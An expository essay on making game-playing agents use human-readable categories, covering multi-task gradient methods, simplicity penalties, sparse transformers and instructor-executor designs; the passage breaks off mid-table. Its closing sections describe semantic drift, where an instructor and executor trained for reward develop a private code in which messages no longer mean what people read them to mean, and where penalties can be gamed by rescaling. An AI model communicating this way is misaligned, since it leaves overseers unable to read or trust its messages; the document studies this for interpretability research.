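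For two weights in the trunk, the playing gradient might be g1 = (1, 0) and the answering gradient g2 = (−0.5, 1). Training subtracts a small multiple of some direction from the weights, and each loss falls by roughly that multiple times the dot product of the direction with the loss's gradient. The dot product of g1 and g2 is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so following the playing gradient alone makes the answers worse. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative.

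A step can improve both tasks even when their gradients conflict. The unweighted sum of the two gradients is (0.5, 1), and its dot products with g1 and g2 are 0.5 and 0.75, so a small step improves both tasks. With a weight of λ on the answers, the step makes the answers worse if λ is below 0.4 and play worse if λ is above 2. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less than the gradient implies and harms the other task more.

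Their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that works against the other:

new g1 = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) × g2 = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

The new g1 is at right angles to g2, so a step along it leaves the answers unchanged to a first approximation. The same operation turns g2 into (0, 1), and the update follows the sum of the two new gradients, (0.8, 1.4). When the dot product is zero or positive, PCGrad doesn't change either gradient.

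The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes a weighted average of the gradients and chooses the weights that make the result as short as possible. Here the weights are about 0.54 for playing and 0.46 for answering, which gives an average of (0.31, 0.46).

| Rule | Direction | Gain in play | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing gradient alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Plain sum | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
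| PCGrad | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The directions have different lengths, so only the balance within each row is meaningful. MGDA helps both tasks equally in this example. If the shortest average is zero, no small step can improve both tasks. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* and other work in this field call this a Pareto-stationary point. Every Pareto-optimal network is at such a point, but other networks can be too.

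### How the special methods fared

Sener and Koltun adapted MGDA to deep networks in 2018. The algorithm normally needs a separate backward pass through the trunk for each task, so they used gradients for the trunk's output instead of its weights. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, this reduced training from 430 hours to 16. They also trained a network to read two overlapping digits. Every fixed weighting they tried did worse than training a separate network for each digit, while MGDA matched the separate networks.

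Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm. PCGrad solved every task in a set of ten and about 70% of the tasks in a set of fifty, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half in either set.

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on these gains. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several special methods with simply adding up the losses. When all of them used standard precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large weights and stopping early, no special method was consistently better than the plain sum. On Meta-World, where the study also stored more past experience and rescaled the rewards more carefully, none was significantly better. One run on the fifty tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

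Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues traced the front in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) by training 54 networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine fixed weightings and six learning rates. They kept the networks small so that the languages would compete. The special methods all gave results on the front that the fixed weightings had traced, and the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during most runs. Making the network larger did improve the whole front.

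The error rates that successive studies reported for CelebA show how unstable the comparison was:

| Study | Weighted or plain sum | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62% | 8.25% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1% | 9.78% | 9.07% |
| Xin and colleagues | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |

Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier studies tuned the plain sum too little, and that many published figures were measured on the data used to choose settings, which makes results look better than they are. In their translation experiments, changing the small set of learning rates they tried caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed.

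The two critical studies differ on whether the weights need tuning. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, even on street scenes where one loss was about ten times the other. On the same scenes, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Tuning λ seems safer for an agent with a question head, especially as neither study tested this case. Xin and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and Kurin and colleagues trained agents on many equally important tasks and left out auxiliary tasks.

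Kurin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier successes. They show that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step. In the worked example, its direction is exactly 1.5 × g1 + 1.4 × g2, close to an ordinary sum with a larger step. MGDA can stop at any point where the gradients cancel, before either loss has reached its minimum. Stopping there reduces overfitting, as can methods that need less computation.

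*AutoScale* (2025) compared 19 sets of fixed weights and found that the successful ones kept the tasks' gradients similar in size. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) splits a robot's reward into separate terms and resolves conflicts between them by priority. A similar rule that gives play priority over answers would project only g2. The step would then be (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which keeps the full gain in play and still improves the answers by 0.5.

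*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports a method that beat equal weighting on synthetic tasks with little conflict, and matched or beat the gradient-based methods without their extra computation. This is some evidence that equal weighting can be improved on, but results on synthetic tasks are weak grounds for rejecting the 2022 findings.

### Two circuits satisfy every rule

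Even if one of these methods works perfectly, and the agent dodges every ship and never miscounts, it may still have the two separate circuits described earlier, one for dodging and one for counting. The policy can ignore the count while both losses stay low, so balancing the objectives does not by itself make the policy use the named categories.

No network does better than the two-circuit network on either task, so it is Pareto optimal and meets any achievable requirement for score and accuracy. The result about wide layers makes it a realistic outcome too, since a trunk with enough room for both tasks can handle both without a tradeoff.

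Measuring gradient conflict wouldn't reveal the separation either. The playing loss doesn't depend on the counting circuit's weights, and the answering loss doesn't depend on the dodging circuit's weights. If each circuit had one weight, the gradients might be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, so PCGrad changes nothing, and MGDA's average, (0.5, 0.5), improves both tasks. A researcher who sees the conflict disappear during training may conclude that learning one task now helps with the other, when the tasks have only stopped sharing weights.

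Some methods might even encourage the network to form separate circuits for playing and answering. Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad with a technique by Suteu and Guo that pushes the two tasks' gradients towards right angles. The gradients of separate circuits are already at right angles, so the technique gives the network no incentive to share circuits between the tasks. Whether it produces separate circuits is an open question.

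Shrinking the trunk would force the tasks to share units, but the shared units might not represent anything a person would recognise. If both heads had to use a single unit, the best compromise might be for it to encode a blend of the number of ships and the direction of the nearest one, and neither head could recover what it needs from that blend.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that applying gradient surgery to a weighted sum corrects the update steps but leaves the objective unchanged. In the combined loss, the playing and answering terms measure only the outputs of the two heads. Only the complexity term can therefore push the network to use the same categories for playing and answering, and it does so only if sharing them makes the network simpler.

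## Why a simplicity penalty might merge the two sets of categories

Armstrong suggests in *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these* that a strong simplicity penalty could make the agent play using the same categories it uses to answer questions, presumably because sharing them takes fewer weights. If good play depends on the number of spaceships, the policy head can use the count that the question head already needs, or the trunk can compute a second count just for play. The second count requires extra weights, which increase the penalty.

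The weak point of this argument is that the policy may not need a second count, because a cruder cue, such as the brightness of the screen, may be enough. Whether sharing still gives a lower penalty then depends on how much simpler that cue is than a count, and on exactly what the penalty measures.

### The price of one unit

A ReLU unit replaces negative totals with zero. Doubling all its input weights doubles its activation, and halving all its output weights cancels this, so the network behaves exactly as before.

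The penalty does change, however. Weight decay, the usual name for a penalty on squared weights, charges half the square of every weight. The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit with an input norm of 4 and an output norm of 1 costs (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. Halving its input weights and doubling its output weights makes both norms 2, and the cost falls to (4 + 4)/2 = 4. No other rescaling is cheaper, and in general

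lowest cost of a unit = input norm × output norm

*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) builds its theory on this fact. If a network minimises its loss under weight decay, the two norms of every such unit must be equal, because otherwise rescaling the unit would lower the penalty without changing the outputs.

Suppose, using invented weights for illustration, that the unit that counts ships has an input norm of 1 and that each head needs an output weight of 1 from it. If one unit serves both heads, its output norm is √(1² + 1²) = √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Two separate counting units would have a penalty of 1 each, or 2 in total. Once the question head uses a counting unit, connecting the policy head to the same unit adds only 0.41 to the penalty.

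Now suppose the policy could play equally well with a cue that has a smaller penalty, c. One unit for the count and another for the cue would have a total penalty of 1 + c, while sharing the count has a penalty of 1.41. Sharing therefore has the lower penalty only if c exceeds about 0.41. If the cue's penalty were a third of the count's, the two sets of categories would stay separate.

Other penalties give different results:

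| Penalty | One shared count | Two counts | Count for answers, cue for play | Sharing is cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.41 | 2 | 1 + c | c is above 0.41 |
| Number of units | 1 | 2 | 2 | always |
| Number of connections, with 6 inputs to the count and j to the cue | 8 | 14 | 8 + j | always |
| L1 on output weights, input norms fixed | 2 | 2 | 1 + c | c is above 1 |

An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights instead of their squares. In the last row it applies only to the output weights. The shared unit has two of these, so its penalty is the same as that of two separate units, and sharing does not lower the penalty even when both heads need the same feature. If the L1 penalty applied to the input weights too, sharing would again have a lower penalty than using two separate units, because the second unit would need its own input weights.

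### What this means for the spaceship agent

These sums don't apply to the original game, where the agent only has to dodge, because no penalty can merge a count with the direction the policy needs.

The sums do apply to the version with a bomb that the agent should save until at least four ships are present. Suppose that the ships vary in size, so that brightness is only a rough guide to their number. The question head needs a real count to answer correctly. The policy could use brightness and accept that it will occasionally waste the bomb on three large ships. If this raises the playing loss by d, and μ is the weight on complexity in the combined loss, the agent does better to share the count when

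c + d/μ > 0.41

With c = 0.3 and d = 0.02, the left-hand side is 0.5 when μ is 0.1, and sharing is better. When μ is 1, it is 0.32, and using brightness is better. So a stronger penalty can separate categories that a weaker one would have merged, because switching to a cue with a lower penalty can then outweigh a small loss of skill. Armstrong asked for a strong penalty, which could be a mistake under weight decay.

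It would help to ask several questions that depend on the same count, such as whether the screen is empty or whether there are more than three ships. If four outputs of the question head each put a weight of 1 on the counting unit, the unit's output norm is 2. Adding the policy head raises this to √5, or about 2.24, so the penalty favors a rival cue only if that cue adds less than 0.24. More questions lower this threshold but never to zero, and they don't lower it if the network answers them from separate units.

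In a real network, a count would come from several layers of units. A second count might have to repeat many of those layers, while a policy that reuses the existing count needs only new output weights. The penalty would therefore discourage a second full count even more. But a cue like brightness may need only one step, so using it could still add the least to the penalty.

### A proof for near-duplicates

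Shenouda and colleagues prove a general version of the comparison between 1.41 and 2. They consider a network with one layer of units, several outputs and a fixed set of training examples. Two of the units have nearly the same input weights but serve different outputs. Removing one of these units and letting the other serve both sets of outputs lowers the penalty by a definite amount, which is 0.59 times the penalty's strength in the illustration. The network may fit the examples less well, but the change in fit shrinks as the two sets of input weights get closer. Below some distance, which depends on the data and the penalty's strength, the merged network has the lower total loss.

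Shenouda and colleagues extend the link between weight decay and the product of norms to the layers of deep networks, if the units are ReLUs or scale in the same way. A game agent can meet that condition, but it breaks the assumption of fixed examples because the screens it learns from change as it gets better at the game. It also breaks the assumption about input weights whenever the policy uses a different cue, since a unit that measures brightness and one that counts ships need not have similar inputs. The worry about Armstrong's proposal is mostly about substitutes like these, rather than the duplicates that the theorem covers.

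The proof also compares two finished networks, so it doesn't show whether training would get from one to the other. If two circuits compute the same count from different inputs, every small step towards merging them might make the network worse. In the robot study by An and colleagues, the policy's connection to the question head stayed weak when it started at zero, which hints at how much the starting point can matter.

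In a small simulation, Shenouda and colleagues trained networks with 150 units to produce three outputs from 50 two-dimensional examples. After two million steps, 5 units were still active under weight decay, and all three outputs used them. With an L1 penalty 85 units were still active, and with no penalty 130 were. But a random network with five units had generated the training data, so a small shared solution existed, and no simpler cue competed with it. The two penalties also differed in strength, because the researchers used the largest L1 penalty that still let the network fit the data, and it was a thousand times weaker than the weight decay.

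Larger networks seem to share much less than they could. Shenouda and colleagues took VGG-19, an image classifier trained with weight decay, and replaced its last hidden layer of 512 units with a narrower equivalent of 99. Accuracy changed only from 93.91% to 93.90%, and the sum of the squared weights fell by only about 0.2%, from 3823 to 3817. Weight decay evidently favored the narrower version only very slightly. A penalty on the number of units would have distinguished the two versions clearly, but it is harder to train with because gradients can't directly reduce a whole number.

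### When several tasks produce recognisable features

Even if both heads share the same units, those units may mix several features. For example, a trunk could store the number of ships n in one unit and the remaining fuel f in another, or it could store n + f in one and n − f in the other. Both versions contain the same information, and a head can recover n from the mixed version by averaging the two units.

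*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) shows that a penalty can select between such versions. Without a penalty, linear heads make the same predictions from either version. But a head that needs only n uses one unit in the separate version and two in the mixed one. If each head may use no more units than the number of features its task requires, the mixed version exceeds the limit.

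Their theorem guarantees that every learned component then corresponds to one true feature, apart from its scale and its position in the list. It assumes that:

- there are infinitely many tasks, each of which depends on only some of the features;
- the heads are linear;
- the features and the tasks' weights on them vary enough;
- for every feature, the tasks that don't need it cover all the other features between them;
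- the learned representation has exactly as many components as there are true features.

A game agent has only a handful of questions and one policy, but that may still be enough. Questions that each ask for a single feature easily satisfy the coverage condition, though the policy is harder to accommodate. Suppose the agent answers a question about n, while its policy needs both n and fuel, f. No task uses f without n, so the trunk can store n and n + f without increasing the penalty, because the question head still uses one unit and the policy still uses two. The trunk then has one unit per feature, but the second unit stores a mixture instead of fuel alone. A question about fuel would remove that option, which is a good reason to ask about everything that matters for play and not just the feature of interest.

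The assumption about the number of components is a bigger problem. A trunk with hundreds of units has room for both the named features and a crude cue, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Policy heads may also have several layers, and Lachapelle and colleagues leave nonlinear heads to future work.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images with known properties. The label for each task was a weighted sum of a few of these properties, plus noise. For some strengths of the penalty, the learned components matched the true properties closely, even when those properties were strongly correlated. An alternative method that assumes independent properties did much worse under strong correlation. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that the right strength is hard to choose because accuracy on new data doesn't reveal it: a mixed representation can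 predict just as well.

### Recognisable features without a penalty

A network can also separate features without a simplicity penalty. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that training several tasks through shared layers seemed to encourage this. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that networks must separate features under certain conditions.

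Suppose an agent receives noisy readings of a ship's position and has to report which side of several straight lines the ship is on. Since the readings are noisy, the best answer is a probability, which depends on the ship's distance from the line. The probability of being on the left might be 55% for a ship just to the left of a line and 99% for one far to the left. The distances can therefore be calculated from the probabilities, and the distances from two lines that cross are enough to determine the ship's position. An agent that gives the right probabilities for both lines must have an estimate of the position in its internal state.

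The theorem requires exactly correct probabilities, some noise, at least as many questions as hidden quantities, and lines (or their equivalent in more dimensions) whose directions span the whole space. If the network produces its answers through a common S-shaped function, a weighted sum of activations approximately recovers the position. With randomly chosen lines and many more questions than quantities, the coordinates are also at right angles to each other.

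Vafidis and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next. They fitted a readout of the position using points from three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The readout explained 96% of the variation there, compared with 97% when they fitted it using all four quarters. Networks with fewer questions than hidden quantities did badly.

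The spaceship agent would break several of these conditions. Its screen has no noise, so it can be certain how many ships there are, and answers given with certainty don't reveal distances. Vafidis and colleagues found that a network trained without noise did not form the same internal map. The agent also has far too few questions. The positions of six ships involve twelve coordinates, but the count is only one question, and it doesn't correspond to a straight line through those coordinates. Adding noise to the screen and asking many questions about positions would bring the agent closer to the theorem's conditions. Even then, the theorem would not show that the policy uses the information.

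The two theorems lead to apparently different conclusions about whether a penalty is necessary because they use different standards. Lachapelle and colleagues require one component for each feature. Vafidis and colleagues accept any set of directions in the activations, and most individual units in their networks responded to both coordinates. A penalty is probably necessary to identify a single unit that counts ships, but it may not be if a weighted sum of many units is enough.

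### The model with the fewest edges

None of these theorems involves an agent that acts in a game. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021) applies a simplicity penalty in reinforcement-learning environments, but to a model of the game rather than to a policy. One network turns the screen into a small set of features. Another predicts each feature's next value from the current features and the agent's action, with on–off switches that control which of these inputs it can use. Each switch that is on is an edge in a graph of causes and effects, and training searches for the graph with the fewest edges that still predicts well.

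The features also have to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or predict the reward. Otherwise the system could predict the future perfectly by making every feature constant, which Volodin compares to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness.

His penalty counts edges, whereas a more common approach is to make most features zero at any given moment. He argues that this sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a readable description. It isn't sufficient because a program could give each state of a small game its own code consisting mostly of zeros, and states one move apart might then have completely different codes. Cartpole shows that it isn't necessary, since simple equations connect the positions and velocities of the cart and pole even though these are almost never zero.

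Volodin also explains how a network can get around a penalty. Suppose each switch is a dial between 0 and 1, and training penalizes the sum of all the settings. The network can turn a dial down to 0.01 and multiply the signal by 100 in a later layer. This lowers the penalty, but the network still uses the input. He therefore made the switches strictly on or off and sampled them at random during training.

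Finding the smallest graph is a hard search problem. With 20 possible inputs, there are about a million combinations of switches, and checking each one would mean fitting a new model. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Volodin's approximate method recovered the smallest graph in a toy environment and did well in a grid world, but it has not worked on problems much larger than that. CauseOccam has no question head either, so it shows that a penalty can find a compact model of a simple game, but not that a penalty can merge the categories for answering and playing.

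### Language models with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether sparse connections make a network readable. In experiments at OpenAI, the researchers trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

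The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other unit stayed frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

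The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects a quotation mark and another registers its type. An attention step, which copies information between positions in the text, then carries the type to the end of the string. People can follow this whole process, and its parts match categories they already have.

But these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models like these are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. A small game agent might be practical, since it could need far fewer weights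 than a language model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, examined single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison included a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, so the result is less likely to be specific to Python code.

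Neither study tested whether two tasks that need the same fact use the same units. The limit on connections should encourage this sharing, as in the table above, because a connection used for a duplicate can't be used for anything else. To test this, an experiment would have to train two heads that could share a feature, offer one of them a cue that needs fewer connections, and vary the limit.

### Simple for a network, simple for a person

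The strongest reason to doubt Armstrong's argument is that a simplicity penalty measures weights, units or connections, while people find a description simple when it uses ideas they already have. Weight decay is a common penalty of this kind, yet researchers still understand little about how large networks work. Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

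One of their own circuits shows how the two kinds of simplicity can differ. It predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 connections. On short lists the average is a good measure of nesting depth, and a question head trained on such lists could use it to report the depth correctly.

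Unlike the depth, however, the average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers could make the model close a nested list with only one bracket by making the list very long. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. They worked out both failures from the circuit, so the model was in one sense readable, but the category it used was not the one people have. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so sparsity neither caused the shortcut nor removed it.

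Volodin had a milder version of the same experience in a toy environment, where the method found a correct graph that was simpler than the one he expected. The environment was small enough to check by hand, so nobody was misled. In a larger game, someone searching the network for the expected features and failing to find them might conclude that the network had no model.

Sparse networks don't always separate concepts neatly, either. In the more complex circuits that Gao and colleagues studied, some concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Some units carried information in how active they were, so knowing when they switched on was not enough to explain them. The researchers analysed three circuits in detail, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

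However, the circuit for quotation marks contains just the categories a programmer would choose, although nobody supplied labels for them. Games are also a favourable case because people wrote them. Volodin notes that a Cartpole image contains 720,000 numbers, although four variables describe the motion. An Atari screen contains 100,800 numbers, but the console's memory holds only 128 bytes. Some of those bytes store things a player would name, such as the number of lives. The shortest description of how a game works may therefore be close to the one its programmers had in mind.

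This is a better argument for penalising a model of the game than for penalising a policy. A model has to account for everything that affects what happens next, whereas a simplicity penalty favours policies that leave out any variable that doesn't improve their moves.

The labels reduce this problem for the features that people ask about, because the penalty can favor only quantities that give the right answers in training. When all the ships are the same size, those quantities include the area of lit pixels, and a penalty may well merge the two sets of categories around that area. Varying the ships' sizes rules the area out, which no penalty on weights can do. The training screens also have to include cases that people find hard to label correctly, because the simplest way to match human labels may be to predict what people would believe.

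## Passing instructions to a separate executor

A simplicity penalty can favor agents that use the categories they report when playing the game, but an agent can still play without them. Armstrong's instruction-passing method prevents this because the executor, which moves the ship, receives only the instructor's messages.

### An executor that cannot see the screen

Suppose each message in the spaceship game gives the number of ships, from one to six, and the side the nearest one is on. There are twelve possible messages, and if two screens lead to the same message, the executor can't treat them differently:

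probability of move a on screen o = Σ I(m | o) × E(a | m)

The sum runs over all messages m. I(m | o) is the probability that the instructor sends m when the screen is o, and E(a | m) is the probability that the executor then makes move a. No circuit for dodging can bypass the named features, because the instructor can affect the controls only through messages. Researchers can easily test whether a message matters by changing "two ships" to "five ships" on its way to the executor and watching what the ship does.

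Armstrong proposed this strict version in *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*. Most of the systems people have built are looser, because their executor receives the game state o along with the message m. Its rule is therefore E(a | m, o), and it can ignore m whenever o is enough to choose a move.

The looser design is more practical because an executor that can't see the game must receive all relevant information through its instructions, as fast as the game changes. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent gained nothing from a separate network's predictions of the game features, probably because it also had to aim. An executor with no other input would do much worse. Concept bottlenecks have the same problem, since all information must pass through a layer of named features.

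The strict version also doesn't guarantee that the messages are true. Suppose the executor has a fixed rule to drop the bomb when it receives a count of four or more. If three huge ships appear and the bomb would save the game, the instructor gets more reward for sending "four" than for sending the correct count, so training teaches it to use "four" as a code for "drop the bomb". A command can't be false in this way, but Armstrong wants the instructor to translate the screen into features, so its messages have to describe the game correctly. Penalising wrong counts would help, but it would require labels and involve the same trade-offs as the question-answering approach.

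### Giving orders in a strategy game

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, built a working instructor and executor for MiniRTS, a real-time strategy game. Each side gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. Most of the seven unit types are weak against a particular other type. For example, spearmen do well against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen.

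Pairs of people first played against simple programs. One person wrote instructions in ordinary English. Only the other controlled the army, and they had to carry out the instructions whether or not these were a good way to win. The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 were distinct. Some were simple commands, and others were as involved as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine". The human teams won 58.6% of their games.

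Hu and colleagues then trained one model to imitate each role. The instructor model observes the game and decides whether to give a new instruction, which it usually picks from the 500 that people used most. For each unit, the executor model weighs the last five instructions, chooses one of seven types of action, such as attacking or gathering, and then chooses a target. Researchers call such a pair a latent language policy, because the language is an intermediate step between observing the game and acting in it.

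As a comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an executor that copied human moves without any instructions. They then played different versions of the pair against it:

| How the executor receives an instruction | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives none (the comparison model against itself) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One code for each whole instruction | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| The words, without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
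| The words, in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

About half of the 16.7-point gain in wins came from having instructions at all, even as arbitrary codes. The other half came from reading them as words. An executor that has learned "build 2 archers" and "build 3 dragons" can apply some of what it learned to "build 3 archers", while one that treats every instruction as a separate code has to learn each from scratch. The version with codes also received less information, because all rare instructions shared a single "unknown" code. Word order matters for instructions like "attack the dragon with the archer", which has the same words as "attack the archer with the dragon".

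Giving the instructor more instructions to choose from also helped. With the best executor, the win rate was 47.8% with 50 instructions, 55.4% with 250 and 57.9% with 500. This is encouraging for Armstrong's proposal because it suggests that one network can efficiently control another using a vocabulary people already use, at least when both networks have learned it from people.

However, both models receive the game state, as both people did, so the executor could in principle infer the instruction from the same information the instructor has. Hu and colleagues noticed that the executor sometimes acted without an instruction, which they attributed partly to people having done the same and partly to the model not having learned how actions depend on instructions. The win rates therefore show that instructions improve play overall, but not that any particular move depended on an instruction.

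Human pairs sent about 14 instructions in an average game of 16 minutes, or roughly one every 70 seconds. That rate is enough for instructions like "build 3 dragons" when the executor can see where to put them. An executor that couldn't see the game would need messages throughout those 70 seconds.

### How a meaning can flip while the score rises

Imitation keeps the words tied to their human meanings, but it doesn't train the models to play better than the people they copied. The obvious next step is reinforcement learning, which rewards the pair for winning. The reward doesn't depend on what the messages mean, so the two models may settle on a private code in which English words no longer mean what they mean to people. This change during training is called semantic drift.

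In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) analysed this drift in a very small game. The instructor sees either a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and presses the red or the blue button. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the executor presses red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

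Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and q the probability that the executor presses the button it hears named. The pair succeeds if both do what their words would mean to a person, or if both do the opposite:

expected reward = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If q rises slightly, the reward changes at a rate of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p rises slightly, it changes at a rate of 2q − 1. Training moves each parameter in proportion to its rate. Jacob and colleagues use half these rates, which only changes the unit of time, and they assume that training takes infinitely small steps:

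rate of change of p = q − ½

rate of change of q = p − ½

So an executor that follows instructions more than half the time pulls the instructor towards the human meanings, and an instructor that names the wrong button more than half the time pushes the executor away from them. To see which of them prevails, it helps to add and subtract the two equations. The quantity p + q − 1 grows in proportion to itself, so it is multiplied by e^t after time t. The gap q − p shrinks in proportion to itself, so it is multiplied by e^(−t). Combining the two gives

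q = ½ + ½ × [(p₀ + q₀ − 1) × e^t + (q₀ − p₀) × e^(−t)]

where p₀ and q₀ are the starting values. The second term fades, so the sign of p₀ + q₀ − 1 decides the outcome. If the starting values add up to more than 1, both parameters rise to 1 and the words keep their meanings. If they add up to less than 1, both fall to 0.

Suppose that the executor starts at q = 0.6, so it usually presses the button it hears named, and the instructor starts at p = 0.3. Their sum is 0.9, and the formula becomes

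q = ½ − 0.05 × e^t + 0.15 × e^(−t)

This equals one half when e^(2t) = 3, so t = ½ × ln 3, or about 0.55. After that, the executor is more likely to press blue than red when it is given the instruction "push red".

| Time | Instructor (p) | Executor (q) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
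| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By the end of training, the instructor sends "push blue" for every triangle and the executor presses red. The pair never makes a mistake, but a person reading the messages would misunderstand every one of them. Nobody could detect this change in meaning from the score, because the reward rises throughout training.

The executor in this game sees only the message, as in Armstrong's strict version, so its play depends entirely on the messages, and changing one would change the move every time. The pair passes the test of using its messages, but not the test of using them as people do.

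The partner that starts further from one half determines what the words end up meaning. If the instructor had started at 0.45 instead of 0.3, the sum would have been 1.05 and the words would have kept their original meanings. An untrained instructor should start near one half, so an executor with some training on human instructions would normally determine the meanings. But with hundreds of messages instead of two, some may start on the wrong side by chance.

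Holding the executor fixed prevents the flip in this game. With q fixed at 0.6, the instructor's rate of change is always positive, so p rises to 1. But the expected reward can't exceed 0.6, because the executor never learns to follow instructions more reliably. Training both models together removes this limit but risks drift.

### One executor with two opposite tasks

Jacob and colleagues propose a way to train both without the flip. They add a second task with the rewards reversed, so that blue is rewarded for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own instructor, and the two instructors share one executor.

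If both instructors start at 0.3, they give the order "push red" for a triangle 30% of the time. In the first task this is usually the wrong order, so it pushes the executor away from the human meanings. In the second task, "push blue" is the right order for a triangle, so the same starting value pushes the executor towards them. The two effects cancel out, and q doesn't change at first. But because q starts at 0.6, training moves each instructor towards the order that a person would give in its own task. The first instructor's probability of giving the order "push red" for a triangle rises and the second's falls. Once they have separated, the orders in both tasks lead to the executor being rewarded for following their human meanings, and q rises to 1.

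Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two instructors, the equations are

rate of change of p₁ = ½ × (q − ½)

rate of change of p₂ = −½ × (q − ½)

rate of change of q = ½ × (p₁ − p₂)

Jacob and colleagues prove that if p₁ and p₂ start equal and q starts above one half, the executor never drifts, wherever the instructors start. The result covers only this game, in which the second task exactly reverses the first and training gives the two equal weight. It also covers only agents with one adjustable number each. Such an agent can't, for example, ignore what it hears and always press red.

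The equal start matters because if the first instructor begins at 0.2 and the second at 0.4, with the executor still at 0.6, q falls below one half at about t = 1.25 under the same equations, and the meanings flip in both tasks. Designers can easily avoid this by giving every instructor the same initial weights. It's harder to find tasks that are exact opposites. In the spaceship game, a reversed task might reward the agent for hitting ships instead of avoiding them, but there is no obvious opposite of counting them.

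### Drift in MiniRTS

Jacob and colleagues tested whether training on several tasks helps in a real game. They started from Hu and colleagues' imitation-trained models and continued training with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor could choose only from the 500 common instructions, so the sentences would always be good English and only their meanings could change. They created extra tasks by altering how strong the units were against one another, which changes the army a player should build.

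Reinforcement learning raised the win rate in the original game, against a pool of simple programs, from 30.3% to 65.7%. An executor that served three instructors, one for each of three sets of rules, reached 76.5%. Jacob and colleagues then paired each executor with instructors it hadn't trained with, on the reasoning that an executor with a private code should do badly when a stranger gives the orders:

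| Instructor | Rules | Executor trained on one game | Same, with three times the training | Executor trained on three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
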